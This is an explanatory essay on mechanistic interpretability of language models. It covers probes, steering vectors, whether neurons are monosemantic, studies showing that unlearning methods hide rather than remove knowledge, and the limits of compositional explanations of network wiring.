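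Someone who only needs a probe to filter harmful prompts can largely ignore whether it would also work on a random network, as long as it works on new prompts. But if someone claims that training gave the model a concept of harm, the probe should clearly outperform the same kind of probe on a random network. Even then, the probe only shows that the activations contain the information, and an intervention is needed to show whether the model uses it.

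### Steering along one direction

Steering adds a vector v to the residual stream with a chosen strength α:

x → x + αv

The later layers then turn this change into a different output, which we can measure without explaining how those layers work. Shone and Dunlap found that the output vectors of single neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do.

Such a measurement applies only to the conditions tested. The next layer may correct the change less at another strength, and the effect of combining several directions may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

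A question about a model's outputs can lead to one about its wiring, as in Shone and Dunlap's experiments on "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. It is easy to measure whether a model does worse on a test of this knowledge after unlearning, but harder to tell whether the knowledge is gone, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use in its answers. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after unlearning and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

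### Are neurons the right parts?

When the wiring matters, researchers need to identify the parts it connects. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the first step was to find the correct components, and that neurons were unsuitable because many are polysemantic. Several studies from late 2026 question this.

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

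According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated inputs started with a simple function that then expanded. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final set of inputs looks arbitrary unless one knows how the neuron developed.

Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron may still add different concepts at different times, for example through its positive and negative activations. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

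Tigges and colleagues studied a larger model from the same family as Qwen3-32B. This model routes each token to some of its "experts", which are alternative MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have either a single role or one role that matters far more than the rest.

The sparsity result may depend on the model and on which neurons one counts. inneratom-ai reports that the same model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under this rule, rather than 7.8%, if one includes an expert that is always on. In two other models of this type, the neurons looked selective largely because the model had sorted the tokens before sending them to the experts. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

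Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two sides. Linsefors expects networks to pack overlapping features into the residual stream but not into MLP neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference, and partly because Bushnaq and colleagues, using parameter decomposition, found fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are MLP neurons. If Linsefors is right, the parts may be easy to describe while the signals between them remain hard to separate.

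### Why clean parts don't replace wiring

Clean neurons would make a compositional explanation easier because researchers could avoid using a trained dictionary and the errors it introduces. If neurons' outputs keep the same meaning from layer to layer, researchers can also more easily work out what a later component receives from an earlier one.

The components x + 1 and 2x are simple, but the result of combining them depends on which runs first. Facts in language models pose a similar problem. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, even though most of these neurons stand for concepts related to the fact. Each neuron may be easy to describe, but the descriptions don't show which neurons can replace each other.

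Some of the evidence for clean neurons comes from studying connections. Tigges and colleagues identify a neuron's roles by tracing which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output. Cammarata re-examined a well-known example of superposition in an image model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. The original interpretation was that later neurons recover the car feature from this mixture, but Cammarata now says that none do.

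Whether explaining one component is enough also depends on the purpose of the explanation. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers originally hoped to explain harmful behaviour and predict it in situations outside the training data. Labels that are accurate on ordinary text are not enough to do this.

### Objections from complexity

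In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that better parts or wiring diagrams will lead to an explanation. They compare AI models to complex systems such as the weather, whose behaviour comes from a huge number of interactions, and doubt that anyone can reduce such behaviour to a few simple mechanisms. They also doubt that a description short enough for a person to understand could capture a terabyte-sized model. They favour studying high-level representations spread across the network.

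This is a strong argument against expecting a short and complete explanation of a large model. It is a weaker argument against explaining particular behaviours, such as how a circuit closes quotation marks, although the most complete explanations of this kind are of small or specially trained models. A compositional explanation also doesn't have to start from the smallest parts. If high-level representations are the right components, we still have to explain how they combine.

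Another reply is that people understand some enormous systems, including processors with billions of transistors. They group transistors into logic gates, gates into larger units, and so on, so nobody has to think about every transistor at once. But engineers design these units to have simple connections. Training may not produce such units in a neural network, so researchers have to find out whether they exist.

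*Obstructions to Compositionality* (Puca, Hadzihasanovic and colleagues, 2023) uses category theory to classify the ways a property of a whole can fail to follow from the same property of its parts.

A road map can illustrate the problem. Suppose that two regions share the border towns P, Q and R, and that all roads are one-way. The western region has roads from A to P and from Q to R. The eastern region has roads from P to Q and from R to B. We describe the west by the border towns one can reach from A, which is only P. We describe the east by the border towns from which one can reach B, which is only R. Both descriptions are correct, and together they suggest that there is no route from A to B. But there is one, and it crosses the border three times:

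A → P → Q → R → B

The regions determine the answer, but our descriptions left out the roads that start and end at the border. If we add the western road from Q to R and the eastern road from P to Q, we can work out the route. Similarly, the exact functions of a neural network's components and their wiring always determine its output, but short descriptions may omit something that matters only in combination. For example, a description of what a backup name mover does in normal runs omits what it does when the name movers are inactive.

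### When the diagram is too large to follow

Adding the missing details makes the descriptions longer, and a complete diagram may become too large for anyone to use. By inneratom-ai's measure, the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons on each token and the largest about 286,000. At one label per second, a person would need 79 hours to read the neuron labels for a single token in the largest model. These neurons also form about 41 billion pairs, and the neurons in any pair might interact.

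A useful diagram therefore needs larger parts that still allow correct predictions.

Language models can help build such a diagram by labelling neurons, tracing connections and summarising the results. Readers then have to trust that the summary leaves out only what doesn't matter. One way to check is to use Wang and colleagues' comparison, removing the same parts from the summary and the model to see whether both still behave alike.
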